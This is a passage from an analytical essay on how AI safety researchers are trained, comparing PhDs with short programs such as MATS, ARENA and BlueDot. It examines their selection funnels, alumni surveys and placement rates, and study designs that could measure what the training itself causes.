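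The opportunity cost of a PhD depends on the thesis topic. One commenter thought Gleave had overstated it, because doctoral students spend most of their time on research and can work on safety from the start. Others replied that this helps only students whose supervisors allow it. A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology estimated that developing and judging research programs had taken up less than 1% of their working time. Gleave advises choosing a supervisor carefully and using safety conferences, shared offices and internships to make up for what a department lacks.

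*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, disputes the step about feedback in Gleave's argument. It describes students who work alone for months, meet a supervisor once a week at most, and may find that the supervisor isn't an expert on their topic. They also lack the computing power and model access that researchers at companies have. The writer still agrees that a PhD builds research taste, because students can have ideas and watch them fail. So the two mostly disagree about how often students get a good supervisor. Gleave had a good experience and the other writer had a bad one, but neither has data on how common each is.

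Another critic thought that many doctorates teach bad research habits, and that almost any other job is better preparation than working under a poor supervisor. Gleave disagreed with the second claim. He said that even an average PhD drills students in basics such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty. He said he often found these missing in work by people in AI safety who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. He couldn't tell how much of his impression came from universities admitting people who were already able.

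The most serious objection is to the claim that research leads are scarce. Gleave concedes that if existing approaches to safety are roughly sufficient, the most valuable work may be to carry them out. The demand for iterators in the 2025 interviews suggests that many employers were acting as though that were true. A commenter who described himself as a research lead said that few jobs let leads pursue their own ideas. He said that large funders had narrow interests, small grants were slow and short, and academic posts paid little. Gleave largely agreed, and said that funders and employers often support only ideas they can quickly recognize as exciting. So the field may be short of leads for the research that funders already favor, while other people able to lead struggle to find support.

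All of these arguments rest on the experience of the people making them. Gleave wrote that a PhD "has a better track record than most alternatives", but he didn't show who had become a research lead by each route.

### Who leads research now

Gleave remarks that most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs, but he offers no stronger evidence. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Those two exceptions are consistent with Gleave's remark, and they don't show that short programs produce research leads either. The two people appear to be Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Chris Olah of Anthropic, and Nanda's role at MATS has been as a mentor.

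The share of research leads who have PhDs means little without the share among everyone they could have been chosen from. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous machine learning experience, and some never went to college. If a company had 1,000 technical staff, 500 of them with PhDs, and 60 of its 100 research leads had PhDs, then most leads would have PhDs. But 12% of the PhD holders would be leads, compared with 8% of everyone else, a modest difference. PhD holders may also be older on average, which could explain some of that gap. Anthropic's figure covers all its technical staff, so the share of PhD holders on its safety teams may be higher or lower.

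Formal requirements vary even within Anthropic, as two listings for non-safety jobs show. For a job training models, which pays $340,000 to $560,000 a year, Anthropic asks for at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. For a research job on model design and training, it lists a master's or PhD among the qualifications.

Safety teams seem to put less weight on PhDs than they did in 2018. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, recommended a machine learning PhD because his team most lacked people with that degree or equivalent experience. A reader of the later *AI safety researcher career review* commented that this might no longer hold, citing a newer interview with Leike. In 2024, commenters on Gleave's post said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs, while DeepMind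 had usually wanted one for research scientists but not for research engineers. That difference could affect who leads research if research scientists are more likely to become leads, but no company appears to publish promotion data by degree.

Some short-program alumni reach senior positions. Kidd took part in the MATS pilot and now helps run MATS. He named three alumni who had started new lines of research or come close: Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Paul Riechers of Simplex. He thought there were probably dozens more, but he was speaking from memory.

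The nearest thing to a count of alumni who lead research is MATS's claim that 10% of its earlier alumni, about 22 people or more, co-founded organizations. Founding an organization isn't the same as leading research, and the figure leaves out alumni who lead teams inside existing organizations. It also doesn't show how many founders had PhDs. Kidd said about 15% of fellows arrive with one, so if degrees made no difference, about three of 22 founders would have a PhD. Even if the true number were six, a difference of three people would be weak evidence that the doctorate had helped.

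At least five of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's list are in leading positions. They are the three professors, plus Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who run safety nonprofits. Still, some people on the list have had much longer to advance in their careers than any MATS alumnus, and becoming a professor almost always requires a PhD.

No one seems to have published how many mentors in the short programs have PhDs, or how many are alumni of such programs. Both would be easier to count than research leads across the field, because the programs name many of their mentors publicly and the mentors' careers are usually online. But the count would miss leads who don't mentor, and it would overrepresent alumni who stayed close to the program that trained them.

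## How selection shapes the results

Every program's placement and publication rates depend partly on whom it admitted. Most programs publish little about how they choose, but MATS is an exception. Its unsigned analyses from May 2026 track applicants to its summer 2026 cohort from application to offer, and test whether earlier cohorts' applications predicted the scores that mentors later gave the fellows.

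### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Applicants began by describing their experience and motivation and picking research tracks, such as theory, policy or empirical research (experiments on AI models). A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS passed the highest scorers on. These applicants chose particular mentors, who reviewed them and ranked the ones they wanted. The counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

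| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of the previous row |
|--|--|--|--|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% | 40% |
| Invited to a test or interview, or otherwise considered further | 519 | 24% | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 9% | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% | 67% |

MATS put the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who received no offer on a waitlist. Elsewhere, MATS says that about 600 applicants reached the mentors. That figure probably covers only empirical applicants who got through on their scores, since 638 of the 804 had chosen the empirical track.

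MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, so selection probably explains less of the early cohorts' results than of recent ones. The acceptance rate could have fallen since then because more weak candidates applied, so the drop doesn't prove that fellows got stronger. The rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of everyone who began the process but about 7% of those who completed every stage.

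On the empirical track, MATS used a score from 0 to 4 to decide which applicants reached the mentors. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then reduced the research part by 15% for applicants whose experience was adjacent to the work of the mentors they wanted, and by 40% for those whose experience was distant from it. An applicant with 3 out of 4 for research skills would get 1.5 points toward the total with directly relevant experience, but only 0.9 with a background in a distant field. The second applicant would need to score 1.7 points higher on technical skills to make up the difference. The formula therefore favors people who already do research close to AI safety, who are also the people most likely to have entered the field without MATS.

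According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, about two-thirds of the 147 empirical applicants whom mentors ranked had scores in the top fifth of the pool. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that MATS also added 133 people because a language model had recommended them for a particular mentor. Mentors ranked 17% of them, close to the 19% for all empirical applicants who reached that stage. Neel Nanda, who trains some applicants himself and runs a separate selection process, had 23 trainees in the pool. Of the 14 whose scores were too low, eight were still ranked by a mentor, probably Nanda in most cases. Evidently, a mentor who had seen people work was willing to overrule a score based on their applications.

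Applicants also select themselves. About half of the 791 empirical applicants in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* took an optional test of research judgment. Mentors ranked 26% of those who took it and 11% of those who didn't. But the test-takers already had higher application scores (2.68 against 2.25 on average), so the test can't explain the whole gap.

### Selection after entry

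Selection continues after the program starts. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the spring 2024 extension, and 18 of those 36 answered a follow-up survey about five months after the extension ended. Of the 18, 11 (61%) were working full time on AI safety, 4 (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and 3 (17%) had no job.

If all 50 applicants came from that winter's cohort of 63, the same 11 people give very different rates depending on the group they are divided by:

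| Group | People | The 11 as a share of the group |
|--|--|--|
| Answered the follow-up survey | 18 | 61% |
| Accepted for the extension | 36 | 31% |
| Applied for the extension | 50 | 22% |
| Whole cohort | 63 | 17% |

Every figure below the top row is a minimum, since some of the people who didn't answer the survey or never reached the extension must also have had safety jobs. But the 61% covers only people who were admitted, applied for the extension, won an endorsement and funding, and then answered the survey.

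MATS says it now accepts over 80% of fellows into the extension, compared with 57% of a 2024 cohort, so reaching the extension is weaker evidence of ability for recent fellows than for that cohort.

### Doctoral admission and dropout

Universities also select in stages, but the data on this are poorer. No national admission rate for computing PhDs appears to be available, and the dropout estimate of 30% to 50% isn't specific to computing. If it holds for computing, 50 to 70 of every 100 admitted students will graduate.

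Dropout may be a stricter filter than admission for PhD students. An admissions committee sees grades, references and perhaps a paper, whereas a student and supervisor deciding whether to continue have seen years of research. Some students leave for good jobs, but others leave because their research went badly, so the remaining graduates look better as a group. MATS fellows who finish the 12 weeks become alumni however their project went. It would be fairer to compare doctoral graduates with fellows who reached the extension, because both groups were selected on their research.

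Some evidence on how well doctoral admission predicts later outcomes comes from medicine. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied MD-PhD programs, which train people as both doctors and scientists. None of the measures in students' applications, alone or combined, predicted their performance in the program, their later research effort or where they ended up working, even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths. The measures also did not predict how long students took or who dropped out. Computing departments choose on different evidence, and MD-PhD students have already passed a demanding selection, which makes differences between them hard to predict.

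### A program with no effect

A program can report strong alumni outcomes without changing anyone's career. Consider a hypothetical program close in size to MATS's 2026 cohort. Suppose 2,200 people apply, and 220 of them would go on to work in AI safety whether or not they were admitted. The program admits 120 people, including 72 of those 220. Even if the training has no effect, 60% of its alumni will go on to work in AI safety.

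| Group | People | Later work in AI safety | Placement rate |
|--|--|--|--|
| Admitted | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Rejected | 2,080 | 148 | 7% |
| All applicants | 2,200 | 220 | 10% |

Alumni do more than eight times as well as rejected applicants, entirely because of whom the program admits. The program could publish the 60% figure in good faith, and its alumni would be as able as it claimed.

An alumni survey would inflate the rate further. Suppose 60% of alumni who work in AI safety answer, but only 30% of the others. The survey would then get 43 answers from people in the field and 14 from people outside it, for a placement rate of 75% and a response rate of 48%. MATS's 2024 survey reported a placement rate of 78% and a response rate of 46%. The survey result would therefore look much the same if MATS had no effect, though the resemblance doesn't show that it has none.

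### How well applications predict performance

The example assumes that the program is good at spotting people who will succeed. MATS can partly test this assumption by comparing the scores mentors give fellows during the program with the fellows' original applications.

The usual measure of how well applications predict fellows' scores is variance explained. If application features explain 34% of the variance, predictions based on them have 34% less squared error than guessing the mean for everyone. The typical error shrinks by only about 19%. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, half the fellows in cohort 8 had average mentor scores between 6.6 and 7.8 out of 10. For that cohort, predictions based on applications would cut the typical error from about 0.9 points to 0.7.

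Adjusted R² corrects for the part of the explained variance that is due to chance. The fourth column below shows the variance that features unrelated to performance would explain on average, again assuming five features for cohort 7 and nine for the others.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance in mentor scores explained | Expected from unrelated features | Cut in typical error |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 4% |
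| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 19% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 14% |

Only the cohort 8 result is clearly better than chance. The cohort 7 result is what random numbers would have produced.

Scores on the coding test that applicants took predicted admission to MATS, but not how mentors scored fellows in the program. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test's AUCs (area under the curve) for admission were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in cohorts 7 to 9. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.0. The correlation between fellows' test scores and mentors' scores was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the same cohorts. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

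The figures of 72% to 78% for predicting who would later publish are also AUCs (0.72 to 0.78). The model was tested on the people it was built from, and the cohorts were small, with 26 fellows in cohort 7 and 21 in cohort 8. In a rough calculation with the same assumptions about the number of features, features unrelated to publishing would reach an AUC of about 0.7 in cohort 6, about 0.75 in cohorts 7 and 9, and more than 0.8 in cohort 8. The reported AUCs are therefore close to what chance alone would give. Applicants' publication records may still have some predictive value, because they were the strongest predictor in two consecutive cohorts, which would not often happen by chance.

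### Range restriction

This evidence doesn't show that MATS selects badly, because its mentors score only the fellows it admitted, and those fellows resemble each other on the qualities MATS selected for. When a group's application scores fall in a narrow range, other factors in a project, such as the choice of question or how well fellow and mentor get along, easily outweigh the small differences in score. Statisticians call this range restriction.

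It can be severe. Suppose application scores have a correlation of 0.5 with research performance across all 2,200 applicants, which would make them a good predictor by the standards of hiring. If the scores follow a bell curve and the program admits strictly from the top, the same scores look much weaker among those who remain:

| Group | Correlation between score and performance | Variance explained |
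|--|--|--|
| All 2,200 applicants | 0.50 | 25% |
| Top 800 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Top 120 | 0.21 | 4% |

A program could therefore observe 4% among its fellows even if its selection process worked well. MATS doesn't admit strictly by score, so the real effect is probably milder than in this table. The MD-PhD result has the same weakness because it also covers only people who were admitted.

MATS's 2026 data show a similar pattern. Across all 1,683 empirical applicants, the application score predicted with an AUC of 0.82 which applicants mentors would rank. Among the 791 who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68. MATS calls the lower figure more honest, because the score itself kept most low scorers from reaching the mentors and so guaranteed they would go unranked. But the lower figure is also biased, because leaving out most low scorers restricts the range of scores. If mentors had reviewed everyone,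 the AUC would probably have been between the two.

The application score was more weakly related to results on an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the MATS research groups and gave its applicants a five-hour engineering task. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the correlation between application scores and task results was 0.05 for the 87 people who completed the task. They had already passed several rounds of selection, and with so few people the true correlation among them could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26.

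Even among people who reached the mentors, MATS drew a stronger conclusion from the score than its data support. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting everyone in the bottom 30% or 40% because mentors almost never rank them. But its table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A 30% cutoff would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked people in the table, about a quarter. MATS also found that interpretability mentors put more weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors preferred software engineering and soft skills. A single score will therefore miss some people whom a particular mentor wants.

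Selection can reverse a relationship. Suppose a program rates coding and motivation out of 10 and admits anyone whose total is at least 12. An applicant who scores 9 for coding needs only 3 for motivation, but one who scores 4 for coding needs 8. Among the people admitted, good coders will tend to be less motivated, even if the two traits are unrelated among applicants. This may explain why coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of fellows' commitment to AI safety in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14).

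Selection may also explain why, in MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 40 fellows in cohort 9 with a reference from an academic in AI or machine learning received an average rating of 7.18 from their mentors, compared with 7.67 for the other 46. This result bears on doctorates because many of those referees were probably doctoral supervisors. MATS may have admitted some of these fellows because their strong academic records outweighed weaknesses elsewhere. The gap could also be due to chance, since it is about as large as its 95% margin of error and MATS compared seven types of reference. Fellows with a reference from an AI safety organization scored 0.33 higher than the others, which is well within the range of chance.

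The AUC also helps in judging how realistic the invented program is. If the prospects of applicants who would enter the field anyway and of those who would not follow two bell curves of equal width, admitting 72 of the 220 requires an AUC of about 0.86. With the same 2,200 applicants and still no effect from training, less accurate selection gives these rates:

| AUC of selection | Admitted who later work in AI safety | Placement rate, admitted | Placement rate, rejected |
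|--|--|--|--|
| 0.50 (a lottery) | 12 of 120 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.65 | 28 of 120 | 23% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 45 of 120 | 38% | 8% |
| 0.86 | 72 of 120 | 60% | 7% |

Even moderately accurate selection would make alumni look more than four times as successful as rejected applicants. It is unknown which row is closest to MATS, because MATS has not published outcomes for rejected applicants, including the near-miss applicants on its waitlist. Its AUCs of 0.68 and 0.82 are for predicting mentors' choices, which may be easier or harder to predict than careers. The 10% who would enter the field anyway is also a guess, and a larger share would raise every rate in the table.

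### What mentor scores measure

Mentors' scores themselves limit how well applications can predict them. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that, in cohorts 6 to 9, the combination of mentors' four scores that captured the most variation among fellows was close to a plain average. It captured 60% to 69% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the four scores were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. This implies an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of scores.

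MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives high marks for everything. Fellows may also differ in general ability, so that the best really are better at most things. Comparing independent scores from two mentors of the same fellow could help distinguish these explanations. Some fellows have more than one evaluation, but MATS averages them and doesn't say how closely they agree.

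The four scores may still measure two different things. The second combination of scores captured 21% to 23% of the variation, compared with the 10% to 13% or so expected if the scores had only one thing in common. In cohort 8, the coding test had almost no correlation with research execution (−0.08) but a clearly negative one with both knowledge of AI safety and commitment (−0.33 each). These results cast doubt on MATS's conclusion that predicting the average is essentially the same as predicting any one score.

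Mentors' standards also vary, which is hard to correct for because MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so a typical mentor scores only one or two people per cohort. A fellow with an 8 from a generous mentor may be no better than one with a 7 from a strict mentor. If half of the variation in scores came from these differences and other noise, even a perfect forecast of fellows' ability would explain only 50% of the variance, and the 34% explained in cohort 8 would be about two-thirds of what was possible.

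Mentors aren't neutral judges either, since they chose the fellows they score. *MATS mentor selection*, a post about the winter 2024–25 program, describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisors, who pick mentors, who pick fellows. A high score means a fellow did what the mentor wanted, which may not be what the field needs. One critic outside MATS argued that the typical fellow had become steadily worse over several cohorts, and that by the end of the program half of the fellows could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputed this but accepted that more of its mentors now care mainly about research execution, which it saw as an advantage.

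MATS also said that mentor ratings had consistently risen, but the average in its 2026 analysis fell between cohorts 7 and 8. The averages for cohorts 6 to 9 were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52, and the shares of fellows rated 8 or higher were 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. Cohort 9 did best on both measures, but its mentors may have rated more generously.

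## How much of the outcome the training causes

No AI safety program appears to have followed a comparison group to measure the difference its training made. Programs have instead asked alumni to estimate the difference, or recorded what people were doing before a course and some time after it.

### What alumni think they would have done

When MATS surveyed alumni in 2024 about how the program had contributed to their publications, 78% thought the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, 14% said one to six months, and 8% said the quality was "much higher". These shares add up to 110%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer. If only the 49 or so respondents with publications answered, 78% is about 38 people.

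The estimate depends heavily on how many of the 38 people chose "possibly" and how many chose "probably". Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the work would not otherwise exist, and "probably" means 75%. If all 38 chose "possibly", MATS was responsible for about 20% of the publications. If they all chose "probably", it was responsible for about 59%. The 8% is also hard to interpret. Alumni describing other achievements could say that the quality was "somewhat higher". If they had the same option for publications, MATS's summary leaves out the share who chose it.

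People are not good at estimating what would have happened without a program. One alum who had organized two conferences on alignment theory said that probably no version of them would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. The two speeds may refer to different conferences, but both contradict the claim that the conferences would not have happened at all. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and those who felt they owed MATS the most had the most reason to respond.

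MATS also asked alumni whether it had made any outcome worse. Many said no, but others described drawbacks. A machine learning engineer thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their job. A doctoral student said that leaving temporarily to do unrelated work had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. Someone who probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another felt out of place in the AI safety community afterward and became less involved in it. The 78% does not reflect what people gave up, since a fellow whose paper would not exist without MATS might otherwise have built something else.

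Estimates are more trustworthy when people make them before they know how things turned out. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, report what 63 fellows said at the start of the program they would otherwise be doing that winter:

| Most likely alternative | Share | Fellows |
|--|--|--|
| Alignment research without a mentor | 24% | 15 |
| Working at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% | 13 |
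| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% | 8 |
| Taking classes | 13% | 8 |

By this count, 23 of the 63 (37%) would have been doing alignment research anyway. The question was worded to allow only one answer, but the summary of the results leaves open the possibility that some fellows gave more than one, in which case the true share may be a little lower. MATS could have strongly affected whether the 13 at technology companies entered the field, but it probably mattered less for the eight who expected to have a mentor elsewhere. One fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar program that ran in Berkeley the same winter. Another thought they would have taken a research engineering job at an AI company, but said this might not have been realistic.

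About three-quarters of the mentors who answered told MATS that mentoring took time from their projects outside the program, and 95% said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own work. A full estimate of what MATS adds to the field would subtract the research its mentors would otherwise have done.

In its 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. Increased skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13). But the résumé, connections and reference all help alumni get access to jobs, and if they are grouped together, they rank well ahead of skill, with 75 of the 126 mentions. Neither ranking measures the program's effect, because alumni can list what they received but can't observe which part an employer cared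 about.

### Before and after a course

ARENA surveys participants on the first and last days of its course, and almost everyone answers. The results from its three most recent reports are:

| Course | Participants | Confidence that AI safety is the right field (out of 10) | Self-rated skill in reinforcement learning (out of 10) | Confirmed full-time safety jobs on the last day | Hiring processes that began through the course |
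|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | 7.7 to 8.4 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4 | At least 2 |
| 7.0 (winter 2026) | 29 | 8.3 to 8.7 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8.0 (summer 2026) | 26 | 7.4 to 8.7 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 6 | 2 |

Counting jobs at the end of a course can give a misleading picture of its effect. The six jobs in the bottom row amount to a placement rate of 23% on the last day, but ARENA reports that all six people had their offers before the course began. ARENA called the two hiring processes that began through the course "counterfactual placements", although neither had yet led to a job. Across the three courses, five of 82 participants (6%) had a hiring process they traced to ARENA, and one more found a part-time role. These figures probably understate the effect, because most participants had only just begun to apply, and some will use the course to get into a research program such as MATS.

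Participants' confidence in AI safety as a career rose by 0.7, 0.4 and 1.3 points in three ARENA courses. ARENA took the 1.3-point rise, in ARENA 8.0, as a sign that the course helps people find out whether the field suits them. But participants finished all three courses at about the same level, between 8.4 and 8.7, so the size of the rise depended almost entirely on where they started. The 8.0 cohort had many academics from outside AI safety, whose confidence had more room to rise.

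Self-ratings of skill are also hard to compare over time, because people's idea of a 5 changes as they learn. ARENA noted after 6.0 that some participants had discovered how much they didn't know, so their first ratings had been too high and their real gains were larger than the survey showed. It then began asking participants at the end of the course how accurate their first ratings had been. In 7.0, according to ARENA, about equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and correctly. In 8.0, most thought their first ratings had been accurate, a sizable minority thought they had been too low, and only two thought they had been too high, so the recorded gains for that cohort are probably a little too large.

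The skill gains are still the most believable effect in these reports. Participants in 8.0 rated their confidence in building a PPO agent, a standard kind of reinforcement learning system, at 2.9 out of 10 before the five-week course and 7.6 after it. Hardly anything else in those weeks could have taught them to build one. A before-and-after comparison works well when the interval is short and the thing measured seldom changes on its own. It is much weaker evidence of an effect on jobs, because people often change jobs without any training.

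ARENA also asked participants how long the material would have taken them to learn alone. The average estimate for ARENA 8.0 was 9.6 weeks, compared with the four weeks the course takes. For someone who would otherwise have studied the material alone, the course saved between five and six weeks, which is a modest effect on a career. One participant thought the larger benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. ARENA could test this by following people who set out to study its freely available materials alone and counting how many finish.

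BlueDot Impact has published a comparison over a longer period. It received 450 applications for its 2022 introductory course on AI alignment and offered places to 342 people. From their CVs and stated plans, it judged that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. In 2024 it searched their online profiles and surveyed them, and concluded that 123 (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full time.

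BlueDot doesn't claim that the course caused the whole increase of 105 people. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to begin, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course, although by the end of its post "most of the 20" has become all 20. At about £440 a student, the course cost roughly £150,000, so the choice of whom to credit has a large effect on its apparent value:

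| People credited to the course | Number | Share of the 342 | Cost per person |
|--|--|--|--|
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Everyone who entered with no earlier interest | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | 3% | £13,700 |

Even the middle row could be wrong in either direction. Applicants have a reason to say they want to work in AI safety, so some of the 85 may have been undecided until the course persuaded them. But ChatGPT came out between the two counts, and AI safety attracted far more attention and money afterward, which may be why some of the 20 entered the field. Others were probably students who had to choose a career in those two years anyway.

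Outcomes for the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer would help show how much the course caused, but BlueDot doesn't report them. If 5% of those applicants were working in AI safety by 2024, the course would appear to have had a large effect, and if 30% were, almost none. BlueDot also couldn't compare regular attendees with dropouts, because it didn't reliably record attendance in 2022. It now tracks attendance, but people who attend every week are also likely to be the most committed.

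### Skill, credentials and contacts

Training can help a career in at least three ways. It can make people better at research, give them a credential that strangers trust, or introduce them to people who later work with or recommend them. These should affect different outcomes, and they differ in what they add to AI safety as a whole.

| What the training gives | Outcomes it should change | How to detect it | What the field gains |
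|--|--|--|--|
| Skill | Quality of work, including work done without the mentor | A research task a year later, marked by people who don't know who attended | More or better research |
| Credential | Interviews, grants and admission to a PhD, mostly early in a career | Whether employers respond differently when they can't see the program's name | Little, unless employers would have overlooked an able person |
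| Contacts | References, news of openings, coauthors, choice of topic | The share of later jobs and papers that involve people met in the program | Some new collaborations, and some jobs that merely go to a different person |

A placement rate doesn't separate these three effects. Because safety employers rely heavily on references, a program could raise its rate a good deal without making anyone a better researcher. Publication counts depend more on skill, but also on contacts, since a mentor can supply the research question and the coauthors. Writing a single paper can have all three effects. One MATS alum said that the skills they built and the workshop paper they wrote in the program led directly to a job in alignment.

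The evidence that programs provide contacts is fairly direct, because people know whom they have met. In the 2024 MATS survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the program and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. Rocket and colleagues report that the median fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort made five professional connections and found five potential collaborators. When MATS asked fellows what stood between them and a career in alignment, lack of mentors and lack of collaborators were among the obstacles that shrank most during the program. More than 60% still named their publication record as an obstacle at the end, so fellows seem to gain a sufficient record later than they gain contacts, if they gain one at all.

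The same fellows rated their technical depth 1.5 points higher on a 10-point scale after the program, and their research taste 1.4 points higher. These self-ratings have the same weaknesses as ARENA's, and it is much harder to judge one's own research taste than one's ability to write a particular program.

Confidence doesn't fit neatly under any of the three. At the end of ARENA 6.0, participants described the most valuable thing they had gained. Of the 46 mentions ARENA counted in their answers, 14 were of contacts, 13 of confidence to take on technical safety work, and 11 of machine learning skills. For ARENA 8.0, skills came first with 18 of 39 mentions, and confidence had only five. With 26 answers each time, the change may only reflect differences between the cohorts. If a course gives able people the confidence to apply for jobs they could already do, it can raise placements without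 teaching them much, and the field still gains. MATS alumni also said that the program had made them more likely to apply for jobs.

### The same questions about a doctorate

A PhD can also help through skill, credentials and contacts, and its defenders mostly emphasize skill. Gleave argues that a PhD teaches people to choose research questions, which should improve the questions they pursue years later. The available figures on graduates' first jobs don't measure this, and they would look much the same if companies used the degree to screen applicants.

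A PhD is most valuable as a credential at universities. Doing one in the United States also gives foreign students a legal route into American jobs, but that benefit doesn't come from the research training.

Miserocchi and colleagues provide the best measurement of a credential's value. They found that researchers whose papers ICLR accepted were more likely to join a large technology firm than similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance itself doesn't make anyone a better researcher, so nearly all of the effect must come from the credential and the attention it brings. A fellow's first conference paper may have a similar value, though safety teams may hire differently from those firms.

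The weaker methods work even worse for a doctorate than for a short program. Someone who begins a PhD at 25 and finishes at 31 would have changed a lot in any job, so a before-and-after comparison is nearly useless. Asking graduates what they would otherwise have done requires them to imagine almost six years of another career. Many would have had good options, since people who can get into a strong PhD program can often get a good engineering job.

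### Designs that could measure the effect

To measure the effect of training, someone has to find people who resemble the fellows in every respect except that they didn't attend.

**Near-miss applicants** are the easiest such group to find. MATS had 63 applicants on its waitlist for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people mentors can rank, so everyone on the waitlist had a mentor willing to take them. MATS also wrote that the applicants it only just rejected for the winter 2023–24 program were generally quite talented, and that with more money it would have admitted more fellows. But MATS made its offers to the applicants mentors ranked highest, so the waitlisted applicants were probably a little weaker on average, which would make the program look better than it is. Comparing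 the last people admitted with the first people waitlisted would reduce this problem, as would checking that the two groups had similar publication records when they applied.

Neel Nanda's selection process allows a similar comparison. For winter 2023–24 he accepted 30 people into a month of remote training and chose 10 of them for the main program. Comparing those 10 with the other 20 would show what the main program added to the first month. But he chose them partly on a research sprint at the end of that month, so they may already have been stronger researchers. With groups this small, only a very large difference would be detectable.

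**A score cutoff** can work even better if a program admits everyone above a certain score and nobody below it. If the cutoff is 70, someone who scored 70.1 is hardly different from someone who scored 69.9, so a jump in later outcomes at the cutoff must come from admission. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. MATS has a cutoff, but it mostly determines who reaches the mentors, and most people who reach them get no offer. If applicants just above the cutoff had a 10% chance of an offer and those just below had none, a program that raised placement by 22 percentage points would cause a jump of only 2.2 percentage points at the cutoff. With a placement rate of about 50%, detecting that would take roughly 8,000 applicants on each side. MATS also let some applicants through on a language model's recommendation, which blurs the cutoff further.

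Choosing participants by lottery removes selection bias, including bias from qualities that nobody recorded. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from a small number of exceptional people, so it has a reason not to fill every place this way. It could draw lots for only the last 30 places, among 60 applicants whom mentors considered about equally good. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, who may gain more than the strongest fellows because they have fewer alternatives, or less because they make worse use of a mentor.

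**Matching on other offers** suits the doctorate better. It compares people who had the same offers and chose differently, such as applicants who got into both MATS and a good PhD program. The groups should be similar in ability, since both programs accepted everyone in them. They will still differ in what they want, because people who choose the PhD may be more interested in becoming professors. Near-miss applicants are much less useful here because many people rejected by one computing department enroll in another, so a comparison would show the effect of attending that department, not of doing a PhD. Matching on offers would require programs to share admissions records, or a researcher to ask applicants for every offer they had received.

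### Two studies from medical research

Economists have applied some of these designs to research training in medicine. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied every application for a postdoctoral training grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, between 1980 and 2000. They compared successful and unsuccessful applicants using an ordinary regression and a regression discontinuity. Both methods gave an estimated effect of about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase, so the typical applicant would have published about five papers without a grant.

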